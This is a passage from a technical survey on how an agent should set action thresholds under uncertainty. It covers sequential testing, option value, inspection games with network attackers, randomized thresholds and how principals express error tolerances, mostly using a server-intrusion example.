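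Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model after watching eight people find and correct agents' mistakes. They then had 48 people each try two ways of supervising agents, checking at the times the model recommended and checking only once at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The model minimises time, so it assumes the user can correct any mistake by redoing the work. If an agent is going to delete a database halfway through a task, it needs a check before that step even if the model doesn't recommend one then.

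### Collecting evidence until it is enough

The agent can also look again before deciding. Suppose it can scan the server as often as it likes, at a cost of 0.2 per scan. A scan reports suspicious activity 75% of the time if there is an intruder and 25% of the time if there isn't, and errors are independent across scans. Each suspicious report multiplies the odds of an intruder by 3 and each clean report divides them by 3, so the agent only needs to track the number of suspicious reports minus the number of clean ones.

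Starting from a 5% probability of compromise, the rule with the lowest expected regret is to isolate the server once suspicious reports outnumber clean ones by six, and to leave it running once clean reports lead by four. At those points, the probability of compromise is 97.5% and about 0.07%, respectively. The rule takes about 8 scans on average for a healthy server and about 12 for a compromised one. It leaves 1.2% of compromised servers running and isolates 0.14% of healthy ones. Its expected regret, counting both scans and mistakes, is 1.9, compared with 19 for deciding immediately.

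If an intruder does 2 units of damage during every scan, the agent should isolate the server once suspicious reports outnumber the others by four, which puts the probability of an intrusion at 81%. The lower limit stays the same. As with the analyst, harm during the delay mainly lowers how sure the agent should be before it acts.

Wald developed the sequential test, with its two boundaries, during the Second World War. In his version, the designer chooses acceptable rates for the two errors and calculates the boundaries from them. For error rates of 1%, testing continues until the evidence is about 99 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. With the scans above, the agent stops when one result leads the other by five. This takes about 10 scans on average and gives an error rate of 0.4%. An agent that always ran 19 scans and followed the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the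 time. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

An agent can simplify the decision to wait by considering only whether the next observation is worth getting. Latif and colleagues propose such a rule for voice assistants, which should stop listening once the expected benefit of another moment no longer outweighs the delay. If a user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an assistant that stops listening after "fifty" will act on the wrong number. In a simulation, a simplified version of the rule, which waited before risky actions, added an average delay of 0.44 seconds and reduced how often the assistant acted on words the user then corrected, from 38.6% of cases to 2.4%.

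The one-step rule does badly when evidence has to accumulate. After one clean scan of the server, the probability of an intruder is 1.7%. A suspicious second scan would only bring it back to 5%, where isolating the server and leaving it running are equally good, so the second scan appears worthless. It also appears worthless after a suspicious first scan, because a clean result would only bring the probability back to 5%. An agent following the one-step rule therefore stops after a single scan, and its expected regret is 9.7 instead of 1.9.

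Wald's test assumes that the answer is fixed from the start, but a healthy server can be attacked at any time. If an intrusion begins with probability h in each period, the agent's probability that the server is compromised rises from p to p + (1 − p)h before it sees any new evidence. With h = 1%, an agent that knows a server is clean and then receives no information will pass 5% after six periods. The agent can therefore never decide that the server is healthy and stop looking.

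Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. The agent must balance the risk of a false alarm against the time that waiting gives an intruder. Albert Shiryaev's solution is to act when the probability that the intrusion has already begun reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of 75%, at most one alarm in four comes before the intrusion. Raising the limit to 97.5% reduces this to one in 40, but with scans like those above, it delays the response to a real intrusion by roughly five scans.

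### When one number is enough

Isolating a server at 97.5% and blocking a network at 75% are both threshold policies, in which the agent compares one probability with a fixed limit. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) proves that such a policy is optimal for a defender who never sees the attacker directly and whose only action is to block the gateway between a company's network and the outside. Blocking ends the attack but also cuts off every customer.

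Suppose the defender should block when the probability of an attack is 60% and also when it is 80%. Being at 70% is like having a fair coin toss decide between those two situations without seeing the result. Seeing the result would have no value because the defender would block either way, so it should also block at 70%. The probabilities at which it should block therefore form one unbroken range. Since the defender should certainly block when it is sure of an attack, that range runs from some threshold up to 100%.

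Hammar and Stadler used reinforcement learning to train defenders in a simulation based on measurements from an emulated network with 31 components. The defenders received counts of alerts and login attempts, not the probability of an attack, and learned to block when the total number of alerts passed about 130. In 80% of runs, a rule that blocked at the first alert acted before any attack had begun.

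A second study by Hammar and Stadler, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), gives the defender up to three actions in a fixed order: revoking users' certificates, dropping traffic from suspicious addresses and finally blocking the gateway. Each action has its own threshold, and the threshold rises as the defender uses up its actions. This result also requires, roughly, that more alerts always make an attack more probable. An attack that reduced the number of alerts would violate this condition.

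Their reward settings also show how much a defender gives up by acting. Against an attacker that one action can stop, blocking gains 12.5 if an attack is under way. Waiting one more step gains 1 for keeping the service running but loses 10 if an attack is under way. On that step alone, the defender should block when the probability of an attack is above 4.4%. But blocking a healthy network also gives up the service it would have provided before an attack began, about 100 steps on average. Hammar and Stadler searched for a good single threshold for Shiryaev's method and settled on 75%.

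The attackers in both studies follow a script, and the defender chooses only when to act. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) lets the defender choose between actions on a network of just four machines. Two are targets, and each has one machine between it and the attacker. Resetting an intermediate machine costs 30, resetting the whole network costs 50, and losing a target costs 800. The sensors sometimes give false readings.

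Here the best action depends on how suspicion is divided between the two intermediate machines, as well as on the total probability that something is wrong. If only one machine is suspect, the defender can reset it at a cost of 30. If the same total probability is spread over both, resetting everything for 50 may be better, since two separate resets would cost 60. Until a target is compromised, there are four possible combinations of healthy and compromised intermediate machines, so the defender must track three independent probabilities.

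Booker and Musman found that the best policies could be complex, particularly when the sensors made several kinds of error or the attacker's timing was uncertain. They drew each policy as a graph with one node for each distinct state of belief, and some graphs had more than 100,000 nodes. Even a single threshold can produce many belief states as evidence comes in, so a large graph doesn't rule out a simple rule. The stronger reason to doubt a single threshold is that the right action depends on which part of the network is under suspicion. Booker and Musman expect short, simple responses to work well in many real networks, even when they aren't optimal.

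An agent without a simple threshold can search through possible futures each time it has to act. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, do this for CAGE-2, a standard test of automated defence. The defender can analyse a machine, start a decoy service on it, remove malware from it or restore it to a safe state, which interrupts its service. The search includes analysis among the possible actions, so the program compares the value of gathering information with the value of intervening. With less than 15 seconds of search per decision, it matched the best methods that require hours of training. The principal still has to supply the costs, but nobody can read a single threshold off the resulting policy.

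### What an irreversible action gives up

Some actions also prevent the agent from using what it learns later. Suppose wiping a server costs 100, whether or not there was an intruder, because the company loses its data. Leaving an intruder alone still costs 400. If these are the only two options, the agent should wipe the server when the probability of an intrusion is above 25%.

Now suppose that investigators will know within an hour whether there is an intruder, and that an intruder would do 30 of damage in the meantime. Waiting costs nothing if the server is healthy and 130 if it isn't, or 130p on average. Wiping immediately costs 100, so its threshold rises to 77%. If the probability of an intruder is 40%, waiting costs 52 on average, wiping immediately costs 100 and never wiping costs 160.

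Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in environmental economics in 1974. If a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. In the example, an agent that ignores what it will learn expects to wipe the server in an hour anyway, at a cost of 112 including the damage done by then. Wiping immediately costs 100, so it does that. Waiting costs 52 if the agent uses what it learns, so keeping the choice open is worth 112 − 52 = 60. Adding 60 to the cost of wiping immediately gives 160, which is more than 112, so the agent correctly waits.

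In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) uses Arrow and Fisher's work to argue that maximising expected value is the wrong approach when an error is unrecoverable and its cost unbounded. According to Li, AI systems that do this treat an evolving commitment as a single calculation, and so act too early and with too little regard for the options they rule out. Li also draws on Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an irreversible investment to exercising a financial option. An investor who commits loses the freedom to decide later, so the threshold for committing should be higher.

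The usual reply is that option value should be counted among the costs. The 25% threshold was wrong because the table left out the option to wait, and including it gave 77% with the same method. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is also an expected value. Li's criticism therefore applies to an agent that considers only the present decision, but not to one that plans ahead, as Hammar and Stadler's defenders do.

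The reply has limits. Calculating an option's value requires knowing what the agent might learn, how soon and at what cost, and this may be unknown in an unfamiliar situation. If a loss really is unbounded, no finite number in the table can represent it, and the principal may prefer to forbid the action. Irreversibility also doesn't always favour waiting, because waiting can allow permanent losses too. A company can't make stolen data secret again, just as it can't recover wiped files. If no further information is coming, keeping the choice open has no value and the threshold goes back to 25%.

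### Acting temporarily while asking

A reversible action can protect the server while the agent waits for an answer. Return to the analyst who is always right but whose delay allows 38 of damage. Full isolation costs 20 because the server stays down until technicians have rebuilt it, but suppose that cutting it off only until the analyst answers costs 1 and prevents the damage. Blocking and asking together cost 3 beyond the cost of the best action. Asking with the server still running costs 2 + 38p. The agent now has four choices:

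| Probability of an intruder | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | Leave the server running |
| 0.6% to 2.6% | Ask, and leave the server running |
| 2.6% to 85% | Block the server temporarily and ask |
| Above 85% | Isolate the server without asking |

Without the temporary block, the delay lowered the threshold for isolating without asking from 90% to 31%. The block raises it back to nearly 90%. It also lets the agent take its first protective step at 2.6%, below the 5% at which it would isolate if it had to decide alone.

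A step is reversible only if its consequences can be undone as well as the command. Railway's outage continued for hours after the company regained access to its suspended account. In the agent's table, the loss assigned to a temporary block should therefore include all the disruption it causes, however quickly someone lifts the block.

It can also be hard to know when to lift a block. Boboila and colleagues distinguish temporary responses, such as blocking logins, from permanent ones, such as deleting an account. If an intruder has stolen a password, lifting the block too early lets the intruder back in, while keeping it in place adds to the harm every hour. They argue that no automated system can safely reset the password for a network's main administrator account, because other services may depend on that password in places nobody has recorded. They recommend that the agent contain the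 threat and give the human operator enough information to finish the job.

### Choosing among several kinds of check

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to six options for a language-model agent about to use a tool. The agent can proceed, verify the action first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user to clarify, request approval or abstain. For each option, CASEL multiplies the probability that the action is wrong by the severity of the consequences and by the share of errors the option would miss. It then adds penalties for computation and for interrupting a person, and chooses the option with the lowest total.

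In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, verification catches 58% of errors. At one setting of the weights, it carries a penalty of 0.02, on a scale where the worst consequence is 1. Verifying is better than proceeding when the probability of error times its severity exceeds about 0.034. If an action has a 20% chance of being wrong, the agent should verify it when the severity is above 0.17. At that level of doubt, it can run a harmless search without checking but should check a payment.

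The agent can try reversible changes in a sandbox, but not irreversible commitments. For those, the simulation includes a human approval option, which catches 96% of errors.

Each simulated task had 20 actions. With the same amount of computing, a system that focused its checks on the actions most likely to be wrong had at least one seriously harmful error in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for CASEL. A simpler system that ranked actions by the probability of an error times its severity did slightly better, at 5.8%, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a human, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering severity, and CASEL's fuller calculation mainly reduced the number of actions sent to a human.

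When Zhang and colleagues removed CASEL's use of reversibility, the rate of harmful tasks rose to 15.5%. But that version could only verify, so it also lost the two strongest checks, sandboxing and approval. The result therefore shows the importance of those checks rather than the benefit of classifying actions as reversible or irreversible.

Giving each task a fixed risk budget also made things worse, raising the rate to 11.8%. Once an agent had used up the budget, it had to check even low-risk actions late in the task, which left fewer checks for riskier actions elsewhere. The two-threshold rule avoids this problem because the agent judges each question by what the answer would save.

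Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how well each check works. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful tasks tripled to 21%.

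## Opponents who know or guess the threshold

A fixed estimate of the chance of an intrusion works only if that chance doesn't depend on what the agent does, but attackers can take the agent's rule into account. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Decision theory is enough for someone deciding whether to stay at home because it will probably rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed is in a game with the police, who choose whether to patrol.

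Suppose an agent isolates any server that sends out more than a set amount of data in a day. Intruders are active on 1% of days, and each gigabyte they copy does 4 of damage (in thousands of dollars), so copying 100 gigabytes does the full 400. Isolation costs 20 and prevents all of the damage. Healthy servers send more than 50 gigabytes on one day in 1,000 and more than 20 on one day in 100. The average daily costs are:

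| Cutoff | Intruder always copies 100 gigabytes | Intruder stays just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 20 gigabytes | 0.40 | 1.0 |

Both cutoffs catch every intrusion if the intruder doesn't adapt, so the higher one is better because it raises fewer false alarms. An intruder who adapts evades both, and then the lower one is better because it limits how much the intruder can take. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes the same trade-off, in which a low threshold makes attackers weaken their attacks to stay hidden but also raises more false alarms.

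When intruders adapt, they change both the action threshold and the probability that a server has an intruder. An intruder who copies just under 50 gigabytes does about 200 of damage instead of 400, so the threshold for isolating the server rises from 5% to 10%. The probability rises much more. When intruders always copied 100 gigabytes, a server that sent 49 was almost certainly healthy. Once they know about the 50-gigabyte cutoff, more than half of the servers that send between 20 and 50 gigabytes have an intruder. An agent that still uses its old estimates will leave all of these servers running.

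*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the formal study of classifiers whose opponents adapt to them. In one of its experiments, the costs implied that a spam filter should block a message when it was at least 85% likely to be spam. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each change to it, so the spammer made the fewest changes that would bring the message below the threshold, as long as that took fewer than 20. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards.

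Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allowed for the disguises. For each message, it estimated how likely a spammer was to have produced that message by altering another one. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked none of the 2,412 honest ones. But the researchers assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. When they let both sides keep adapting, the two sides never reached an equilibrium.

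### The inspection game

A simpler model, the inspection game, shows what an equilibrium would look like. The defender decides whether to isolate the server, and the attacker decides whether to attack it. An attacker gains 100 if the defender leaves the server running and loses 300 if the defender isolates it.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Defender pays 20, attacker loses 300 | Defender pays 20, attacker gets 0 |
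| Leave running | Defender pays 400, attacker gains 100 | Defender pays 0, attacker gets 0 |

If the defender never isolates, the attacker should always attack, in which case the defender should always isolate. But if the defender always isolates, the attacker should never attack, and the defender bears the drawbacks of isolation for no benefit. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

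Let a be the probability of an attack and r the probability of isolation. The defender is indifferent between its two options when 400a = 20, so a = 5%. The attacker is indifferent when 100(1 − r) = 300r, so r = 25%. The attack rate therefore equals the defender's action threshold, while the isolation rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs.

Doubling the cost of downtime to 40 raises the attack rate to 10%, because the defender is now indifferent when 400a = 40. Attacks must be more frequent for isolation to be worth its higher cost. The isolation rate stays at 25%, even though a defender might be expected to isolate less when downtime costs more. If the defender isolated less than 25% of the time, the attacker would do best to attack every time, and the defender would then want to isolate every time.

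A defender who estimates the attack rate from past records can misread the same equilibrium. With downtime at 20, attacks occur 5% of the time in the records, and at that rate isolating the server and leaving it running have the same expected loss. The defender might conclude that it could stop isolating without increasing its losses, but the attacker would then attack every time.

If the penalty for an attacker who runs into isolation rises from 300 to 600, the isolation rate falls to 100 / 700, or 14%, but the attack rate stays at 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a model of AI oversight. A larger penalty for the AI system that does the work leads the auditor to check less often, while the system's rate of aligned behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

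Real people don't follow the equilibrium exactly. According to the same paper, inspectors in laboratory experiments check less when punishments are higher, as predicted, but offenders respond to punishment more than the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes this stronger response to the limits of people's strategic reasoning.

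The calculation also assumes that the defender has no evidence about the particular server, that each side knows the other's payoffs, and that neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A defender who underestimates the attacker's gain may isolate too rarely to deter attacks. If the attacker actually gains 200 from a successful attack, deterrence requires an isolation rate of 40%, and a defender who isolates 25% of the time will face an attack every time.

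*Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compares decision theory with game theory and finds that firms usually pay less when they use game theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But game theory requires the attackers' payoffs, which are difficult to estimate, and the attack probability used in decision theory is easier to obtain. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) disputes that a strategic opponent always calls for game theory. The 5% rule is still correct for a single decision if p takes the attacker's reasoning into account, but that p is difficult to find.

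### Adding a noisy signal

Now suppose the defender has a detector that raises an alarm on 80% of attacks and 4% of healthy servers. In equilibrium, the defender leaves the server running if there is no alarm and isolates it after 31% of alarms. The chance that an attack leads to isolation is then 80% × 31% ≈ 25%, the same as before.

The attack rate falls to 0.26%. At that rate, the probability of an attack after an alarm is exactly 5%, so the defender is indifferent between responding and not responding. If attacks were more common, the defender would respond to every alarm and attacking wouldn't be worthwhile. If attacks were rarer, the defender would ignore every alarm and attacking would always be worthwhile. The detector therefore helps mostly by discouraging attacks. It also reduces the share of healthy servers that the defender isolates, from 25% to 1.25%.

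Here the attacker can influence the alarm only by not attacking. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) also let the attacker choose what the attack looks like, while ordinary users don't change their behavior. They find that the defender must choose its cutoff at random. If the cutoff were fixed, the attacker would stay just below it and the defender would lower it in response, and this would repeat until the cutoff caused too many false alarms.

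The random cutoffs have to make every size of attack equally attractive to the attacker. In the model, an attacker who is detected keeps the proceeds but incurs a penalty. If that penalty is 400 and copying ten more gigabytes is worth 40, those ten gigabytes should raise the chance of detection by 10 percentage points.

The attacker in turn imitates ordinary users, but only those whose behaviour resembles the more profitable attacks. If attacks were concentrated at one size, the defender would isolate every server that sent that amount. In equilibrium, the attacker uses each of its chosen sizes just often enough that the probability of an attack, given that size, equals the defender's threshold.

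### Committing to a policy first

The defender can do better by committing to an isolation rate that the attacker knows. If the rate is slightly above 25%, attacking loses money on average, so a rational attacker doesn't attack. The defender then pays 20 about a quarter of the time, or about 5 on average, compared with 20 without the commitment.

| Defender's position | Attack rate | Healthy servers isolated | Average cost |
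|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, no commitment | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| No detector, commitment | 0% | just over 25% | 5 |
| Detector, no commitment | 0.26% | 1.25% | 1.05 |
| Detector, commitment | 0% | just over 1.25% | 0.25 |

Commitment also changes the effect of more expensive downtime. If isolation costs 40, a committed defender without a detector loses 10 instead of 5, but the attacker still doesn't attack.

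*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reaches a similar result for arms control. A stricter test catches more violations but also falsely accuses more states. When inspectors decide privately whether to use a test that can give false alarms, full compliance is not an equilibrium. If they credibly announce a strict enough test in advance, the state complies, and the inspectors' best choice is the least strict test that achieves this. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds that an inspector with several inspections to schedule should use the same random schedule with or without commitment, although commitment changes the other side's response, as with the server's 25%.

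Such a policy is hard to keep to. Once it has deterred everyone, every alarm is false, and an agent that applied the 5% rule to each alarm would leave the server running. If attackers expected this, they would start attacking again. To deter them, the agent must sometimes isolate a server that it believes to be healthy, so the principal has to set the policy for all cases together instead of asking for the best decision in each one.

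Attackers also have to believe the announcement. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that an audit deters cheating when its probability times the penalty at least equals the gain from cheating, if the auditor commits to it openly. If the auditor hides its inspections, people respond to the probability they assume, which may be lower. If attackers think the defender isolates 15% of the time, they expect to gain 40 from each attack, even if the real rate is 30%.

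### Planting evidence to cause false positives

Some attackers want the agent to isolate a healthy server. A competitor or an extortionist may benefit from the downtime, and at a 5% threshold they need only enough false evidence to make an intrusion look 5% likely. Dalvi and colleagues' model doesn't cover this attack, because its adversary can alter only malicious messages.

Suppose an agent receives ten alarms a month, two of them real. Each alarm has a 20% chance of being real, so the agent isolates the server every time. Then someone plants another 50 alarms a month. If the agent keeps isolating the server every time, the planted alarms cost the company an extra $1 million a month. If the agent takes the planted alarms into account, only 2 in 60 alarms (3.3%) are real, and it should leave all the servers running, including the two with intruders. Planted alarms can therefore cause downtime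 or hide a real attack.

Planted alarms also make deterrence harder. If an opponent loses 2 by planting an alarm and gains 10 when the agent isolates in response, planting is worthwhile once the agent isolates after more than 20% of alarms. Deterring the intruder in the inspection game requires an isolation rate above 25%, even if the detector catches every intrusion, so no single rate deters both.

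The principal can change the payoffs instead. Suppose a brief block is enough to stop an intruder but is worth only 1 to someone who wants downtime. If planting an alarm costs 2, that person would lose more than they gain by doing it. Requiring evidence that costs more than 10 to fake also removes the incentive.

### Secrecy and random thresholds

A secret threshold helps against attackers who would otherwise stay just below it, but they may work it out from the agent's decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compared a secret classifier with a public policy of choosing at random between two classifiers for each decision. On card-fraud data, the secret classifier did at least as well at first. Its advantage disappeared within 100 observations when the people it classified shared their results, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. The public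 random policy kept its advantage because knowing the policy doesn't reveal which classifier will make the next decision.

Choosing a classifier at random helps only when disguises are moderately expensive. Suppose passing as harmless is worth $100 to an attacker, and each of two classifiers takes a separate $60 disguise to fool. Against one known classifier, the attacker gains $40. If the defender chooses between them by coin toss, one disguise has a 50% chance of working, so the attacker spends $60 for an expected $50. Fooling both costs $120 for something worth $100, so the attacker is better off not trying. If each disguise cost $40, the attacker would still profit by fooling both, and if each cost more than $100, a single known classifier would be enough.

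Geary and Gouk found the same pattern in three datasets. At the disguise cost where random choice helped most, it raised accuracy over the best single classifier by 13 percentage points for card fraud, 8 for loans and 15 for houses. Using more than two classifiers added little.

An agent can also choose its action threshold at random. This adds little expected cost if the thresholds stay close to 5%, where isolating the server and leaving it running have almost the same expected cost. Drawing a threshold between 4% and 6% for each decision adds at most 4 to its expected cost. But an attacker who can keep the agent's estimate below 4.5% still faces less than a 25% chance of isolation, so attacking is still worthwhile. If the agent draws from between 1% and 9%, the attacker has to keep the estimate below 3% to face the same odds, but the draw can add up to 16 to the expected cost. *A Bayesian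 Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) applies this idea to a defender who periodically draws a new threshold for detecting attacks on sensors. It also derives the conditions under which randomising is part of an equilibrium.

Randomising raises a fairness problem, because the agent may block one customer and not another when the evidence against them is identical. A fixed cutoff also has a fairness problem, as Zuo and Khalili (2026) show in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*. Suppose a bank approves loans at a credit score of 70, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 10 points. Someone who starts at 60 will raise their score and get the loan, but someone who starts at 59.9 won't. If the bank instead picks the cutoff at random between 65 and 75, with every value equally likely, the same 0.1-point difference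 changes the chance of approval by at most 1 percentage point. In their model, applicants know the cutoff before they respond, so randomising treats similar people more equally but doesn't make the system harder to game.

A random policy is also harder to audit. One wrongly isolated server could result from a fault or an unlucky draw, and an auditor would need roughly 150 comparable cases to distinguish an isolation rate of 25% from one of 35%. A secret fixed threshold is easier to check for an auditor who is allowed to see it, but customers can't tell whether the agent applied it correctly to them. The agent can record each random draw, but the record is useful only if the agent couldn't have chosen the number to justify its decision. Geary and Gouk suggest that the draws may need to be audited or publicly verifiable.

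## What a principal can state: cost ratios, error limits and prohibitions

A principal can state its tolerance for error as a cost ratio, a probability threshold, a limit on how often the agent errs, or a prohibition. A threshold of t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t, so a threshold of 5% and a ratio of 19 are the same instruction while the costs stay fixed. If isolating the server costs $60,000 at the end of the month instead of $20,000, an agent given the costs will raise its threshold to 15%, but an agent given only the 5% threshold will keep using it.

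A limit on errors also depends on the detector and the base rate. Suppose that 0.1% of servers have an intruder, and that a detector raises an alarm on 99% of those servers and on 1% of healthy ones. Among 100,000 servers it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm means a 9% chance of an intruder. What the agent should do about an alarm depends on what the principal said:

| Stated tolerance | Response to an alarm |
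|---|---|
| A missed intrusion costs 19 times as much as a false isolation | Isolate |
| Isolate only above 20% | Leave running |
| Isolate at most 1% of healthy servers | Isolate |
| At least half of all isolations must be correct | Leave running |
| Never isolate without approval | Ask |

A principal could easily set a cost ratio of 19 and also require at least half of isolations to be correct, without noticing that the two conflict. With the usual costs, isolating on every alarm costs $22.4 million across the 100,000 servers, including the one intrusion the detector misses, while never isolating costs $40 million. Since 91% of isolations would be mistakes, the agent could meet the accuracy requirement only by never isolating, which would cost an extra $17.6 million. A manager who sees that error rate may think the agent is broken, even though it is choosing the cheaper action every time.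 Meeting both requirements would take a detector that raises false alarms on only about one healthy server in 1,000.

The demand also applies to isolations on average, whereas a threshold applies to each one. Suppose an agent puts the probability of an intrusion at 95% for each of 100 servers and at 6% for each of another 80. If it isolates all 180, about 55% of the isolations will be correct. The demand that ruled out isolation at 9% now allows it at 6%, because the servers at 95% raise the average. An agent that tried to catch as many intruders as the demand allowed could also isolate another 20 servers at 1%, where isolation costs five times as much as it saves.

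### Limits on error rates

The usual way to limit errors is the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) defines it as minimising one error rate while keeping the other below a fixed limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this with minimising either the total number of errors or their total cost.

The best rule under such a limit still has a cutoff. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) applies to a limit on missed cases, the agent should act when the evidence is more than a certain number of times as probable with an intruder as without one. The limit determines that number. The principal has therefore chosen a cost ratio without stating it, and the ratio changes with the base rate. Take the better of the two bell-curve detectors from earlier, with a separation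 of 2, and limit false isolations to 1% of healthy servers. The detector catches 37% of intruders, and its cutoff has these implications:

| Base rate | Chance of an intruder at the cutoff | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1% | 13% | 7 |
| 5% | 43% | 1.3 |

When intruders are rare, the agent isolates servers that are almost certainly healthy, as if missing an intrusion were 70 times as bad as isolating a healthy server. When intruders are common, it keeps servers running even when they are 40% likely to be compromised.

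Error limits are still useful when nobody can quantify the costs of errors. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify. A hospital may find it easier to agree that a test should miss at most 5% of cancers than to agree on the cost of a missed cancer.

A limit is also hard to guarantee because engineers estimate error rates from a sample. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* therefore aims only to keep the true rate below the limit with high probability. To be 95% confident that an agent isolates fewer than 1% of healthy servers, engineers would have to test it on about 300 healthy servers with no false isolations. An agent whose true rate was exactly 1% would pass that test only one time in 20. A principal should state a confidence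 level as well as the limit.

### Prohibitions

A prohibition works like an infinite cost, because no probability is high enough to justify the action. It should name an action rather than an outcome. An agent can always obey an order never to isolate the payroll server. But because it is never quite certain which servers are compromised, it can obey an order never to isolate a healthy server only by isolating nothing, and an order never to leave an intruder connected only by isolating everything. It therefore cannot obey both of the last two orders.

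Even a workable prohibition on isolating the payroll server can be expensive. If the server is 99% likely to have an intruder, leaving it running costs $396,000 on average with the usual figures, while isolating it costs $20,000. Allowing isolation only with approval avoids most of that loss if someone answers the request in time.

A principal can also combine these forms if they say which takes priority. For example, an agent could isolate a server whenever the costs favour it, but need approval for the payroll server. It must also stop after 50 isolations in a day until someone has checked them, which protects against a faulty rule that affects every machine. If the agent keeps reaching this limit and its rules are sound, the principal has probably misjudged the limit or the costs.

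### Asking people for a cost ratio

A company may know what an hour of downtime costs it, but few people have a figure for lost trust or a missed cancer. One way to find their cost ratio is to ask at what probability they would change their decision. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. His answer already allows for the unpleasantness of a biopsy that does find cancer, because he is comparing having a biopsy with not having one. People can easily overlook that when asked how much worse one error is than the other.

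A principal who can't name a single probability may be able to give a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates a diagnostic model at every threshold from 5% to 30%, which corresponds to cost ratios from 19 to about 2.3. If the same action is best across the whole range, the principal doesn't have to choose one number.

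A principal can also say how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. In *Constraints on Restraints*, Scurich and John (2011) asked psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients to make this comparison for tying down patients who might become violent, and received 22 usable answers. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reports that the median former patient equated one wrongful restraint with 141 failures to restrain a violent patient, while the median doctor equated one such failure with seven wrongful restraints. If correct decisions are equally good, the patients' answer implies restraining someone only when the probability of violence exceeds 99.3%, and the doctors' answer implies a threshold of 12.5%.

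Answers can also depend on how the question presents the numbers. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 122 patients and professionals chose between two scans for bowel cancer, one of which found 10% more of the cancers but raised more false alarms. The median participant accepted a 45% drop in specificity, the share of healthy people whom the scan correctly clears. Because only 0.2% of the people scanned had cancer, this meant 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. A quarter of the participants wouldn't trade one error for the other at all. People who accept a 45% drop might reject 2,250 false alarms, so a principal should see case counts as well as percentages. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) described harms and benefits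 as numbers of people in a screened population.

In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) ask about regret instead, because people routinely violate the assumptions of expected utility theory. In the version that *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes, a patient rates on two scales from 0 to 100 how much they would regret having a treatment they didn't need and going without one they did. Ratings of 20 and 80, respectively, imply a threshold of 20%. Extreme ratios are hard to express on these scales. To match the former psychiatric patients' ratio of 141, someone would have to rate one regret at 100 and the other below 1.

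### Comparing detectors instead of errors

People are often inaccurate when they give absolute judgments, so Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, ask only which of two classifiers a person prefers. They call the method metric elicitation. For the server, the principal might see two settings of the same detector, each applied to 10,000 servers of which 100 have an intruder:

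| Setting | Intruders caught | Healthy servers isolated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 336 |
| B | 42 | 138 |

Setting A catches 15 more intruders than setting B but isolates 198 more healthy servers. A principal who prefers A therefore considers a missed intrusion more than about 13 times as bad as a false isolation, which puts the threshold for isolating a server below about 7%. A principal who prefers B has a threshold above that.

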